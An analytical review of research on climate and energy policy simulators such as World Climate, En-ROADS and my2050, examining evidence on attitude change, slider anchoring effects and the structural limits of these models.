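In the United States, people who oppose government regulation of markets tend to worry less about climate change. Among about 160 such people in the 2018 study, urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77, while among supporters of regulation it rose from 0.76 to 0.80, so the gap halved. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that no statistically significant difference remained, but this depends on an unusually strict threshold. Because they ran 104 tests, they counted a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2,000 times. This reduces the risk of reporting gains that are due to chance, but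 it also makes it easier to conclude that a gap has closed. By the usual standard of one in 20, the remaining gap in urgency would be significant.

*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021) examined the question with 2,080 US participants and a fuller measure of values. It compared people who favour individual freedom, competition and clear social ranks with people who favour interdependence and equality. The first group began with less knowledge, urgency and intention to act, but gained more from the simulation than the second, especially in urgency.

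More surprisingly, the individualists' values moved towards the egalitarian side by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the egalitarians' values did not change significantly. According to slides on the study by Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues, 109 of 1,101 people crossed from the individualist to the egalitarian side and 88 crossed the other way. The net movement of 21 people could easily be chance.

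The two results are compatible, since people can shift their answers without crossing the line between individualist and egalitarian. But the large number who crossed in both directions suggests that many people near the middle answer a values questionnaire differently from one day to the next. If so, regression to the mean would move the individualists towards the centre. It should also have moved the egalitarians towards individualism, but the researchers found no significant shift in that direction, so World Climate may well have had some effect on values, at least while people still felt like members of a negotiating team.

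### Workshops for decision-makers

Later evaluations use En-ROADS. *The Climate Action Simulation*, by Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, describes a role-play in which participants choose energy and climate policies and see the results in the simulator. Some participants represent governments, and others represent interests such as conventional energy or clean technology.

*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,246 participants in a climate policy role-play. It found gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted for six months and did not depend on social background or political values. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that many participants took climate actions that they attributed to the session.

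The six-month follow-up is valuable because enthusiasm right after a workshop might be gone by the next morning. But six months also gives outside events more time to change people's views, and those who still answer the survey are probably the ones who liked the session. People also can't always tell why they did something, so a participant who was already thinking of giving up a car may sincerely credit En-ROADS.

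The 2026 study of decision-makers covered 949 people in 37 sessions, and MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) reports that about 32 percent completed both surveys. The hosts included the US State Department, the European Commission and the German energy company EnBW, but also a computer festival and an MBA programme, so not everyone in the sample had much decision-making power.

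Participants answered a short survey on how important climate change was to them, how empowered they felt to contribute, and which policies, up to three from a list of nine, would be most effective. The study's supplement gives the average changes separately for online and in-person participants. Its effect sizes compare those two formats with each other, so the effect of the session itself has to be judged from the average changes. The share of people who chose each policy changed as follows, in percentage points:

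| Policy chosen among the most effective | Online (141 people) | In person (122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | +28 | +33 |
| Cuts in methane and other gases | +8 | +19 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | +12 | +17 |
| Energy efficiency of transport | −4 | −5 |
| Research on new zero-carbon energy | −5 | −1 |
| Carbon capture technology | +3 | −16 |
| Carbon storage in soils | −10 | −7 |
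| Electric transport | −15 | −11 |
| Planting trees | −28 | −31 |

The shifts towards a carbon price and away from trees are large, at 0.58 and 0.52 standard deviations of the individual changes. These figures are not directly comparable with the effect sizes in the 2018 study, which divided by the spread of the answers rather than of the changes. A later section discusses whether participants had learned something true about the world or only what En-ROADS calculates.

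Because people could choose only three policies, some policies may have been chosen less often after the session only because more people used one of their choices on a carbon price. That would explain why fewer people chose electric transport after the session than before, even though MIT Sloan's announcement counts electrification among the proven solutions that leaders learned to recognise.

The attitude changes were much smaller. The average rating of climate change's personal importance rose by 0.03 of a step on a four-step scale, a net rise of nine steps among 270 people and an effect size of about 0.11. Many of them had probably chosen "very important" at the start, so their ratings could not rise. Feelings of empowerment rose by 0.17 of a step, an effect size of about 0.30.

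Kapmeier, one of the researchers, says in the announcement that "the emotional impact" stood out. The survey figures barely support this, so the claim must rest mainly on the 42 interviews. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that interviewees described urgency and hope, and that most said they had taken or planned some action, which for a few meant an internal carbon price or a change in investments. These accounts show what a session can lead to in an organisation, which a four-question survey would have missed. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, since the interviewers asked people what they planned to do differently because of the session, and ended by asking whether they could help reach other groups that might want a workshop.

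The developers took part in all of these evaluations. Climate Interactive's *Peer-Reviewed Research & Publications* lists the evaluations among its staff's work, and members of the project team ran 30 of the 37 sessions in the 2026 study. Participants have one more reason to answer favorably when the person running the session helped build the tool. This is no reason to discard the results, and the 2018 team published its full dataset for others to check.

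### What politicians tweeted

*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares nearly 1.7 million tweets by 140 policymakers who had used the simulator and 447 who had not. Using tweets avoids the problem of people giving researchers polite answers. Policymakers who had used the simulator tweeted more about the urgency and scale of climate change, and more about policies with a large effect on it.

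Politicians were not assigned to En-ROADS at random. Those who accept an invitation to a climate workshop are likely to care about the climate already, and according to the study, those who chose to take part tend to tweet more about it. The analysis partly addresses this problem by adjusting for each politician's usual habits and for the month. The association remains for tweets about urgency and scale, so it can't be explained only by keen tweeters signing up or by everyone tweeting about the same summit.

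The adjustments cannot account for changes in a politician's own interests. Someone who joins an energy committee in March may attend a workshop in April and tweet about climate policy all summer, but would have tweeted about it even without the workshop. A better comparison group would be politicians who had signed up for a workshop but had not yet attended.

### Eight minutes alone with En-ROADS

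Unlike the workshop studies, Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024) randomly assigned participants to groups. The participants were students at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, and the analysis covered the answers of 249 people in four groups. Three groups used En-ROADS online and alone, with eight minutes to find a set of measures that would limit warming to 1.5°C. One of these groups explored freely, another received extra information about the settings, and the third followed step-by-step advice. The fourth group spent eight minutes looking at two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution that limited warming to 1.5°C.

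Using the simulator changed how people rated particular measures. Compared with the screenshot group, En-ROADS users thought taxes on fossil fuels, subsidies for renewables, and energy efficiency in transport and buildings would do less. They thought a carbon price, a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy, and economic and population growth mattered more. Ratings of deforestation and tree planting did not differ significantly.

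None of these differences would remain statistically significant under a correction as strict as the one used in the World Climate study. Still, seven of the nine ratings differed significantly by the usual standard, which would be unlikely if the simulator had no effect.

The lower rating for efficient buildings contrasts with the workshops, where participants' ratings rose. The comparison group may explain the difference. A screenshot of a finished solution shows many measures working together but not how much each contributed, so readers may credit all of them substantially. Someone who moves the sliders one at a time sees how little most measures achieve alone. The workshops instead compared participants' ratings with their own from before they had seen any solution.

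The four groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about the urgency of action, their emotional concern, or their motivation to cut their own emissions, talk about climate change or take political action. They also did not differ in how they judged nine real proposals from the 2021 UN climate conference and the German government's coalition agreement.

The one large difference was that En-ROADS users, particularly those who had explored with extra information, agreed much more strongly that tools such as En-ROADS helped them tell effective policies from ineffective ones. But the screenshot group had little reason to agree, because its members had never used the tool and the researchers had removed hints about where the pictures came from. The users' new confidence also did not lead them to judge the nine proposals any differently.

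### The appeal of carbon removal

Landmann and colleagues also asked which of six factors would do most to limit warming by the end of the century. More En-ROADS users than screenshot readers chose carbon dioxide removal. Workshops seem to have the opposite effect. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that people in workshops learn that technological removal has little impact.

Landmann and colleagues suggest that users grew frustrated with the tiny effects of the measures they tried and concluded that the simulator must leave out the answer. But En-ROADS does include carbon removal. A 2026 study by Olasehinde and colleagues, included in MIT Sloan's list of research with the simulator, uses it to weigh removal against cuts in fossil fuels. The task itself may be a better explanation. People with eight minutes to reach 1.5°C have a strong incentive to push each slider as far as it goes, and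 no one asks them whether removal on that scale is affordable.

The workshop result is also weaker than the summary suggests. The share of people who chose carbon capture technology fell by 16 percentage points in person but rose by 3 online. This was the clearest difference between the two formats, but with eleven comparisons, one such difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the online workshops did much less to make people sceptical of the technology than the in-person ones, which would fit the German result rather well.

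Some of the contrast may be due to how the questions were asked. "Carbon capture technology" could mean filters on a power station, and choosing three policies out of nine is a different task from naming the strongest of six. The German result is also only just statistically significant.

### From effective policies to popular ones

Someone may accept that a carbon price works and still oppose it. *Simulations, perceived climate policy effectiveness and policy acceptance* (Brudermann, Thaller and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to study how believing that a policy works relates to supporting it. In earlier research the paper cites, people's support for a policy was tied most closely to how fair they thought it was, then to whether they believed it would work, and less closely to their concern about climate change. If a simulation is better than plain text at teaching people which policies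 work, it might therefore raise support for those policies.

In *Decoding climate policy acceptance* (2026), Lenk-Ostendorf, who helped write the plan, and colleagues compare how simulation and text-based information influence acceptance of climate policy. Comparing a simulation with text is useful for deciding what to fund, because most governments would otherwise publish a leaflet. It is less useful for isolating the effect of the sliders, because a text lacks the simulation's graphs as well as its controls.

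The Hagen experiment tested only the first half of the argument, and found that the simulator changed beliefs about which measures work. Participants judged whether the nine proposals would be effective and whether they were clearly worded, but weren't asked whether they wanted them. The importance of fairness is a reason to doubt the second half, since a commuter can learn from En-ROADS that a high carbon price lowers the temperature and still think it unfair to people who have to drive to work.

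Information about the future may not be enough to change what people are willing to do. *The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) reports two survey experiments in Spain in which reading about alternative climate scenarios did not make people more willing to act or to pay for climate policies.

### Why workshops might do more than the simulator alone

The workshop studies of En-ROADS and the experiment by Landmann and colleagues used different comparisons, so together they don't quite show that the simulator motivates people in a workshop but not at home. The workshop studies compared participants with themselves before the session. Landmann and colleagues compared users with people who had seen the same simulator's results in pictures. If a projection of more than 3°C of warming alarms people, it could have alarmed all four groups equally, and the experiment would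 have found no difference.

The experiment was also rather small, with about 60 people in each group. It could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a benefit the size of the 0.28 rise in intention after World Climate. It is less likely to have missed a large effect on beliefs about urgency, since the four groups gave almost identical answers about it.

Time is an obvious possible explanation for any remaining difference. Eight minutes is long enough to learn that a slider has little effect, but perhaps not long enough to become angry about it. World Climate participants have at least an hour and a half, and they see their own first attempt fail before they try again.

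The samples differ as well. The Hagen participants were mostly women recruited through a psychology department. They may already have been worried about the climate, but this is hard to know because nobody surveyed them beforehand. Self-selection seems less likely to explain the World Climate gains, because 44 percent of participants had to attend as part of an unrelated course and their gains were similar to the volunteers'.

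Written guidance made no significant difference to concern or motivation in the German experiment. A facilitator's skill also does not seem to matter much. In the World Climate sessions, facilitators who had taught themselves from online materials got about the same results as the core team, except that participants gained more hope with the core team. But every facilitator used the same slides about rising seas, failing harvests and water shortages, which could account for much of the participants' urgency even without C-ROADS. Rooney-Varga and colleagues leave a comparison with traditional teaching to later research.

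People can learn which policies work best in the model without role-play. Only three of the 37 sessions in the 2026 study were role-plays, yet participants' policy choices shifted strongly. Role-play might matter more for feelings, since urgency rose noticeably after World Climate while personal importance barely changed in the En-ROADS workshops. That comparison is shaky, though, because the World Climate study measured urgency with six questions about feelings such as fear and anger, while the workshop survey had one question with four possible answers, which would miss most small changes.

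Kapmeier and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that a simulator's rigour and ease of use affect learning and action through the facilitated experience.

Role-play can also fail to change attitudes. ZSI's *Exploring role playing as a tool for climate change engagement* describes a 2025 study by Koller and Pahl in which students debated climate policy in assigned roles. Their beliefs about climate change did not shift significantly overall, although those who enjoyed the discussion expressed stronger belief that climate change is real. The discussion may have convinced them, or students who were already convinced may have enjoyed it more. Slides from ZSI, apparently on the same project, show that results varied by class. Classes in urban areas tended to finish with stronger beliefs and intentions, while the class with the youngest students rated its discussion as poorer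 and believed in climate change less than before.

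## Anchoring on the starting positions

None of these En-ROADS studies varied the simulator's starting positions, so they could not measure anchoring. A British team varied them in an experiment with my2050, the UK government's energy calculator for the public.

### Reasons for finishing near the default

Suppose a carbon price slider starts at $100 a ton, and a user moves it to $90 and stops. If the $100 influenced the user more than it should have as evidence, the user was anchored. The standard examples involve estimates of quantities. *What have I just done?* recounts that people who are first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles give a higher estimate of its length than people who are first asked to compare it with 70 miles.

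But the user might have stopped at $90 for other reasons. One is deference to designers who know more about carbon prices. For an assumption with a true value, there is a rough rule for how much deference is reasonable. If the user's guess and the default err independently, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate compromise gives the default a weight of

w = u² / (u² + d²)

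where u is the typical error of the user's guesses and d is the typical error of the default. Someone whose guesses about world population in 2100 typically miss by 2 billion, and who sees a default that typically misses by 1 billion, should move four fifths of the way to the default. Only a pull beyond that would be anchoring. The rule doesn't apply to a lever, because a policy choice has no true value, though a user may still take its starting position as a hint about what is feasible.

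Another reason is inertia. Someone who wanted $50 may have got bored of dragging, or thought $90 was close enough. This distorts what the tool records but doesn't change what the person thinks.

The wording around the slider can also affect the answer, an effect known as framing. In *How the public imagines the energy future*, Braunreiter, Stauffacher and Blumer (2020) asked Swiss residents about the share of renewables in the energy mix in 2050. Everyone saw a slider from 0 to 100 percent and a reminder that the share had been 21 percent in 2016. The researchers asked most participants how high the share should be according to their own values, and asked a smaller group how high it would be, given economic and political realities. Both groups saw the same numbers, so the numbers could not explain any difference between their answers.

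### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman described a way to measure anchoring in 1995. One group of people estimated some uncertain quantities without any anchor. The researchers then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and used them as low and high anchors for other people. Researchers now often summarise the result as an anchoring index. For a slider, it is

A = (F<sub>high</sub> − F<sub>low</sub>) / (S<sub>high</sub> − S<sub>low</sub>)

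where S is the starting value that each of two groups sees and F is the group's average final answer. If a carbon price slider starts at $5 for one group and $100 for another, and the groups finish at $60 and $79, the index is 19/95, or 0.2. An index of 0 means that the starting value made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the groups finished as far apart as they started.

The index measures the whole pull of the starting value, whatever its cause. A model of inertia by Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, helps to show why this matters. They had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States arrange sliders to show how far apart the steps of a life satisfaction scale seemed to them. The sliders started in random positions. In the model, people weigh the accuracy of their answer against the effort of moving a slider, which gives

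final position = (1 − λ) × intended position + λ × starting position

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for people who mind the effort more. If two groups intend the same answer on average and have the same λ, the intended positions cancel out and the anchoring index equals λ. An index of 0.2 could therefore come entirely from people who knew what they wanted and stopped dragging too soon. It could also come from people who dragged the slider exactly where they wanted it, after the starting value had changed what they wanted. Asking for the answer again without the slider would help to tell these apart.

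### The my2050 experiment

Demski, Spence and Pidgeon (2017), in *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, gave the my2050 tool to 2,214 people in Great Britain in August 2012, in samples broadly representative of the adult population. The tool has 14 levers, seven for energy supply and seven for demand, each with four settings from 0 (no effort) to 3 (the highest effort). Users cannot submit their future until it cuts emissions to 20 percent of the 1990 level.

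The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the tool:

- For 1,800 people, every lever started at 0.
- For 204 people, the levers started in a high-technology scenario, with nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture at 3, wind and other renewables at 0, and few changes in how people use energy.
- For 210 people, the levers started in a low-carbon-living scenario, with offshore wind, other renewables, home efficiency and changes in travel at 3, and nuclear power and carbon capture at 0.

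Both scenarios already met the emissions target. The table gives the average final setting of eight levers, calculated from the percentages Demski and colleagues published for each setting. Starting values are in brackets, and the index compares the two scenario groups.

| Lever | Started at zero | High-technology | Low-carbon living | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1.17 (0) | 1.56 (3) | 0.82 (0) | 0.25 |
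| Carbon capture | 1.59 (0) | 2.14 (3) | 1.12 (0) | 0.34 |
| Biofuels | 1.90 (0) | 2.34 (3) | 1.44 (1) | 0.45 |
| Offshore wind | 2.12 (0) | 1.89 (0) | 2.55 (3) | 0.22 |
| Other renewables | 2.18 (0) | 1.93 (0) | 2.57 (3) | 0.21 |
| Home efficiency | 2.33 (0) | 1.99 (1) | 2.69 (3) | 0.35 |
| Heating fuel | 1.88 (0) | 1.61 (1) | 2.32 (2) | 0.71 |
| Manufacturing cuts | 1.13 (0) | 1.15 (1) | 1.18 (1) | none |

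For nuclear power, for example, the groups started 3 steps apart and finished 0.74 of a step apart, so the index is 0.74/3, or about 0.25. This means about a quarter of the original gap remained. For carbon capture a third remained, and for biofuels nearly half.

Among people who started from the high-technology scenario, 28 percent chose the maximum for nuclear power, compared with 13 percent of those who started from zero and 7 percent of those who started from low-carbon living. A minister could report that 28 percent of the public wants as much nuclear power as possible, or only 7 percent, depending on which version went online.

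Some preferences appeared in every version. Offshore wind started at 0 for people given the high-technology scenario, but only 8 percent left it there, and the group raised it to nearly 2 on average. All three groups included a lot of renewables and energy efficiency, and used nuclear power the least of the low-carbon sources.

Demski and colleagues suggest that starting positions influence people most when their preferences are weak or uncertain, citing the large differences between groups in nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels. The index supports this for carbon capture and biofuels, but hardly for nuclear power. Nuclear power's 0.25 is so close to offshore wind's 0.22 that chance could easily explain the difference. Support for renewables was high in every group, but the starting positions moved it almost as much as they moved support for nuclear power.

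### Zero is a starting value too

Starting a lever at 0 may also anchor people, because 0 is itself a position. In my2050 it means roughly that present trends continue, and someone who raises nuclear power from 0 to 1 might have stopped at 2 if the lever had started at 3. The group that started from zero may therefore not have given its true preferences, so its choices are not a neutral baseline for measuring how far the scenarios pulled the others away. The experiment can show that the groups differ, but not which of them was closest to what people would want after careful thought.

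Some of the zero group's levers started in the same position as those in a scenario. Nuclear power started at 0 for both the zero group and the low-carbon-living group, but their final averages were 1.17 and 0.82 respectively. The lever's own starting value cannot have caused this difference of 0.35, which is nearly half the difference between the two scenario groups. Carbon capture also started in the same position for both groups, and its final averages were 1.59 and 1.12.

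The biofuels result goes against simple anchoring, in which each lever's starting value pulls its final value towards itself. The lever started at 1 in the low-carbon-living scenario and finished at 1.44, while for the zero group it started at 0 and finished at 1.90. In the high-technology scenario, the home efficiency and heating fuel levers also started higher than in the zero group but finished lower.

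The emissions target probably explains much of it. People who started from zero had to cut emissions a lot before they could submit anything, which gave them a reason to raise almost every lever, including ones they didn't much like. Demski and colleagues note that the target is difficult to reach without some biofuels. People who started from either scenario had already met the target. Someone in the low-carbon-living group who disliked nuclear power could leave it at 0, because wind farms and changes in daily life had already cut emissions enough.

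The average time people spent ranged from about 9 to 12.5 minutes, and those who started from zero took longest. Demski and colleagues think a ready-made scenario may lead people to reflect less on their choices, but it may also just leave them with less to do.

The target doesn't explain the gap between the two scenario groups as easily, since both scenarios met it. Someone who firmly preferred one future would move the levers to it from either starting point. But many people would probably accept any of a dozen futures that meet the target, and would have little reason to leave the one on the screen, especially when removing the nuclear plants means finding the same cut somewhere else. All three groups were, on average, "fairly happy" with the futures they created, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the starting position changed what people submitted without causing them to make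 a mistake.

The scenario groups also read a sentence that the zero group did not see. It said that a possible future had already been created, which met the target mainly through changes in how energy is produced or, in the other version, through changes in lifestyle. It then asked them to explore this future and "change it to create your own vision". Some people may have taken this as a sign that experts considered the scenario sensible. Others may have thought their task was to improve a plan about lifestyle change, and so made choices that fit it. This could explain the result for heating fuel, which started only one step apart in the two scenarios and finished 0.71 of a step apart. It would be odd if this lever's own starting value had influenced people two or three times as strongly as that of nuclear power or carbon capture.

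In *Public engagement*, a commentary on the experiment, Chatterton (2017) expects other framings to have similar effects, such as how a tool describes its options or whether people use it anonymously online or in a workshop. In a sense the experiment already included another framing, because it randomly assigned the starting values together with explanatory text and a target already met. This combination clearly influenced people's choices, but to isolate the effect of the starting values, researchers would have to vary one lever's start at a time and keep everything else the same.

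### An effect that the averages hide

Demski and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how far people wanted to reduce manufacturing growth. The averages were indeed almost identical, at 1.13, 1.15 and 1.18. But the published percentages show that the starting position still mattered:

| Final setting for manufacturing | Started at 0 | High-technology (started at 1) | Low-carbon living (started at 1) |
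|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 38.8% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 2.5% | 5.7% |

When the lever started at 1, far more people finished at 1. The average hardly moved because 1 was already close to it, so the starting position drew answers from both above and below.

This is probably the clearest evidence in the experiment that a lever's starting value pulled people's answers toward it. The two scenarios were nearly opposites, with different accompanying text, yet the share of people at 1 was the same in both. The result cannot show whether the cause was inertia, deference or anchoring, but it does show that an index based on averages can be close to zero even when the starting position influences many people's answers. This is most likely when designers choose a moderate default, as they often do.

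### Starting positions in ordinary surveys

Survey researchers have also tested sliders without a scenario, which removes the problem of the target. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments with between 490 and 3,744 participants each. On 101-point scales, such as ratings of warmth towards someone, starting the slider at 25, 50, 75 or 100 led significantly more people to give exactly that answer. On 21-point and 7-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the starting position affected answers in two surveys of University of Trento students, with 6,343 and 4,124 participants (*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*).

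A cluster of answers at exactly 75 looks more like inertia than anchoring. Someone whose judgement had been drawn towards 75 might settle on 70 or 80, but someone who can't be bothered to move the slider will answer 75. Inertia could also explain the difference between the scales. On a seven-point scale, the next point stands for a noticeably different opinion, so people have more reason to move from the starting position. On a 101-point scale, a person who feels about 70 may not bother to correct a 75.

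If the same were true of simulators, my2050 should have been fairly resistant to anchoring, because its levers have only four settings. Its results shifted anyway, which is another sign that the scenarios as a whole caused much of the change. En-ROADS might be more susceptible, since its carbon price can take many values between $0 and $250. But the comparison is limited, because people usually know roughly how warmly they feel towards a politician, whereas few have a view about the right amount of biofuel for Britain in 2050. A starting position can more easily influence someone who doesn't already have an answer.

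Forecasting is closer to this second case. *Fooling with facts* (2019) describes an experiment in a forecasting app that collected 13,000 predictions. Some users saw factual information chosen to act as an anchor. More extreme anchors moved the predictions further and made people disagree more. Users who had forecast well before were as strongly affected as everyone else, so a simulator's defaults may sway experienced forecasters too. The anchors were facts rather than random numbers, so people can apparently give accurate information too much weight, and they may do the same with a default taken from a respectable projection.

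### Whether the influence lasts

Demski and colleagues surveyed people's general attitudes before and after they used my2050. Concern about climate change barely changed, with averages of 2.89 and 2.90 on a four-point scale. People became slightly more prepared to reduce their own energy use, a little more favourable to renewables and a little less favourable to fossil fuels. These changes did not differ significantly between the three versions of my2050.

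The high-technology scenario therefore led people to submit futures with more nuclear power and carbon capture, but there was no sign that it changed their wider outlook on energy. This fits the idea that many of them accepted what was on the screen because it was good enough. It is also mildly reassuring, since an effect absent a minute after the session is unlikely to appear a week later.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, though. The survey measured how favourable people were to various energy sources in general, and it did not include carbon capture. Someone can feel the same about nuclear power and still change their mind about how much of it a reasonable plan includes. With only about 200 people in each scenario group, the survey could also have missed small differences. A more direct test would have been to close the tool, ask people how much nuclear power Britain should have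 in 2050, and ask them again a week later.

Some experiments outside simulators have found that anchoring can last for days. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes experiments that showed people randomly chosen numbers to shift their beliefs. In the one on economic expectations, the numbers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The effects weakened with time but were still detectable 10 to 14 days later. The few other studies of how long anchoring lasts have given mixed results. The effect of a simulator's default might last longer than that of a number in a survey question, because the user spends several minutes working with it, or it might fade sooner, because the user sees many other numbers in the same session.

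### Giving people a best case and a worst case

One possible way to stop people anchoring on a starting scenario is to show them two opposite ones. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested something close to this with 68 business students in Turkey. The students saw graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, then forecast the next week's demand. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

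One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in mild terms for one group and strong terms for the other. For one phone, the best-case scenario mentioned favourable reviews, and the worst-case scenario described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. Neither contained numbers.

The students without scenarios missed the correct value by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those who read the mild pair and 23.4 for those who read the strong pair. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The scenarios also did not reduce the students' overconfidence, although they were included to draw attention to extreme outcomes.

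To explain why the two scenarios did not cancel out, Goodwin and colleagues looked at the last point on each graph, which people tend to take too seriously when they forecast. In their statistical model, for the less noisy products, each unit of demand above the product's average in the last week raised the forecast by 1.06 units without scenarios and by 1.52 units with them. For one product, which averaged about 122 units a week and ended with a week of 99, the model implies a typical forecast of about 99 for students without scenarios and about 92 for those who had read both.

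Goodwin and colleagues infer that the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. After a bad week, the supplier dispute seemed to explain it. They did not observe the students' thinking, but the inference fits the numbers. The result also goes beyond the usual kind of anchoring. A student who anchored on 99 and adjusted too little would forecast between 99 and the average, while a forecast of 92 means the student saw a decline and expected it to continue.

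The students behaved more sensibly than their errors suggest. The scenarios were useless only because the researchers had built the data that way. In a real company, news of a supplier dispute would be a good reason to lower a forecast. The experiment was also small and had no group that read an equally long text unrelated to demand. Still, the students did not notice that the scenarios had made them less accurate. They rated the scenarios as useful for forecasting, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale.

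Opposite scenarios can also make each other seem more extreme. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues report two further experiments, on product demand and a stock market index. They asked people for a forecast assuming that a particular best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, even though the opposite scenario had no bearing on what would happen in the one they were asked to assume.

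A simulator calculates the outcome of each scenario itself, so contrast between scenarios cannot distort the numbers it displays, but it could still affect the user's own estimates. Someone who switches between an optimistic and a pessimistic preset might think that the two futures are further apart than the model shows, or that the one that better fits recent news is more likely.

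## What users cannot adjust

Users who dislike a simulator's starting positions can move the sliders, but they can't change the model's structure, the range of a slider, the graphs the designers chose to show, or any goal the designers built in. Sliders mostly hide structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equations themselves are right.

### Five doublings

Suppose a milestone is five doublings away, and a simulator's only slider sets how long a doubling takes, from 5 to 7 months. The designer has assumed that every doubling takes equally long, so the milestone arrives after 25 months at one end of the slider and 35 at the other.

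If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the five doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4 and 3.9 months, or about 24.6 in total. If each later one takes 10 percent more time instead, the total is about 36.6 months. The hidden choice changes the answer by about 12 months, compared with 10 for the slider. Users can't reproduce either total with the slider, because they would need a constant doubling time of 4.9 or 7.3 months.

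In general, the time to the milestone is

T = d × (1 − r<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − r)

where d is the length of the first doubling, n is the number of doublings, and r is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. When r is exactly 1, the time is simply n × d. The slider changes d, while the designer has fixed r at 1.

| Doublings to the milestone | Constant, slider from 5 to 7 months | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 10% more time |
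|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 to 14 months | 11.4 months | 12.6 months |
| 5 | 25 to 35 months | 24.6 months | 36.6 months |
| 10 | 50 to 70 months | 39.1 months | 95.6 months |

The hidden choice hardly matters after two doublings, and someone with rough measurements of only two doublings could not tell which version is right. After ten doublings, it matters almost three times as much as the slider. If each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, any number of them fits into 60 months, which is a good reason not to trust that version for long either.

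Adding a second slider for r would help, but users would still have to assume the same percentage change every time. Someone who expects doublings to speed up for two years and then slow down, perhaps because money runs short, could not enter that view. Thompson and Smith (2019) explain in *Escape from model-land* why an unknown structure is harder to deal with than an unknown input. Statisticians have good methods for narrowing down an input, which is a number, but a structure is a function, and it is not clear how to assign probabilities to all the functions that might be right.

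In chaotic systems such as the weather, even a small mistake in the equations can eventually make a forecast badly wrong, which Thompson and Smith call the hawkmoth effect. The better-known butterfly effect comes from small errors in the starting data, and forecasters account for it by running the model many times from slightly different starting points. That doesn't help with the hawkmoth effect, since every run uses the same faulty equations. The doubling example isn't chaotic, but it has the same limitation: a user can try every slider position and never see 24.6 months.

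A model's structure can also rule out an event. Thompson and Smith give the example of economic models that central banks used before the 2007–8 financial crisis. These models had no financial sector, so they may well have been unable to represent a banking collapse.

### The fixed target in my2050

Users of my2050, the British energy calculator in the experiment on starting positions, could not submit a future until it cut emissions by at least 80 percent. Parliament had made this target law in 2008, so it was reasonable for a government department to ask the public how to meet it rather than whether to. But this requirement means the submissions can't show whether people supported the target.

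Allen and Chatterton, in *Carbon reduction scenarios for 2050*, analysed 10,983 futures that volunteers submitted in 2011. Over 90 percent of the volunteers said they were happy with the world they had created. However, someone who found no acceptable way to cut carbon by 80 percent could not record that, and may have closed the page without submitting.

Participants in the survey by Demski and colleagues also had to meet the target before they could continue. About 22 percent dropped out, but they did so evenly across the survey's sections, so the target does not seem to have driven many people away. It could still have led some participants to submit a future they didn't much want.

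Most of the 2011 volunteers went further than they had to. Only 27.5 percent submitted a cut of exactly the required 80 percent, and 17.4 percent submitted a cut of 95 percent or more. These results are weak evidence about the general public, because 91 percent of the volunteers were concerned about climate change, compared with about 70 percent of people in representative surveys.

In my2050, the target and the available settings together limited what people could express about biofuels. The target was hard to reach without some biofuels, and Allen and Chatterton point out that the simulator had no setting without them. Even the lowest setting used British energy crops covering an area half the size of Wales. Someone who opposed growing crops for fuel could do no better than choose that setting, and then had to find large cuts elsewhere. A high average for biofuels is therefore poor evidence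 that people like them.

The results for fossil fuels are easier to interpret. According to Demski and colleagues, people could meet the target with that lever at its lowest setting, where fossil fuel supplies grew by more than a quarter, but only about 1 percent did so. Since the target did not require a higher setting, the other 99 percent probably wanted less fossil fuel, or at least thought a low-carbon future should have less of it.

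### Missing settings and missing costs

Users of my2050 could not express some of the most ordinary opinions, such as that nuclear power, onshore wind or home temperatures should stay as they were. The lowest setting for nuclear power was none in 2050, and the next was four times the 2011 level. For onshore wind, the lowest setting was no turbines and the next was 8,000, at a time when Britain had about 3,000. Users could set the average home temperature to 16, 17, 18 or 20°C, but the average at the time was 17.5°C.

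Someone who wanted to keep nuclear power at its existing level therefore had to choose between abolishing it and quadrupling it. Quadrupling was the most common choice among Allen and Chatterton's volunteers, at 37 percent. This figure doesn't separate those who wanted many new reactors from those who only objected to abolishing nuclear power.

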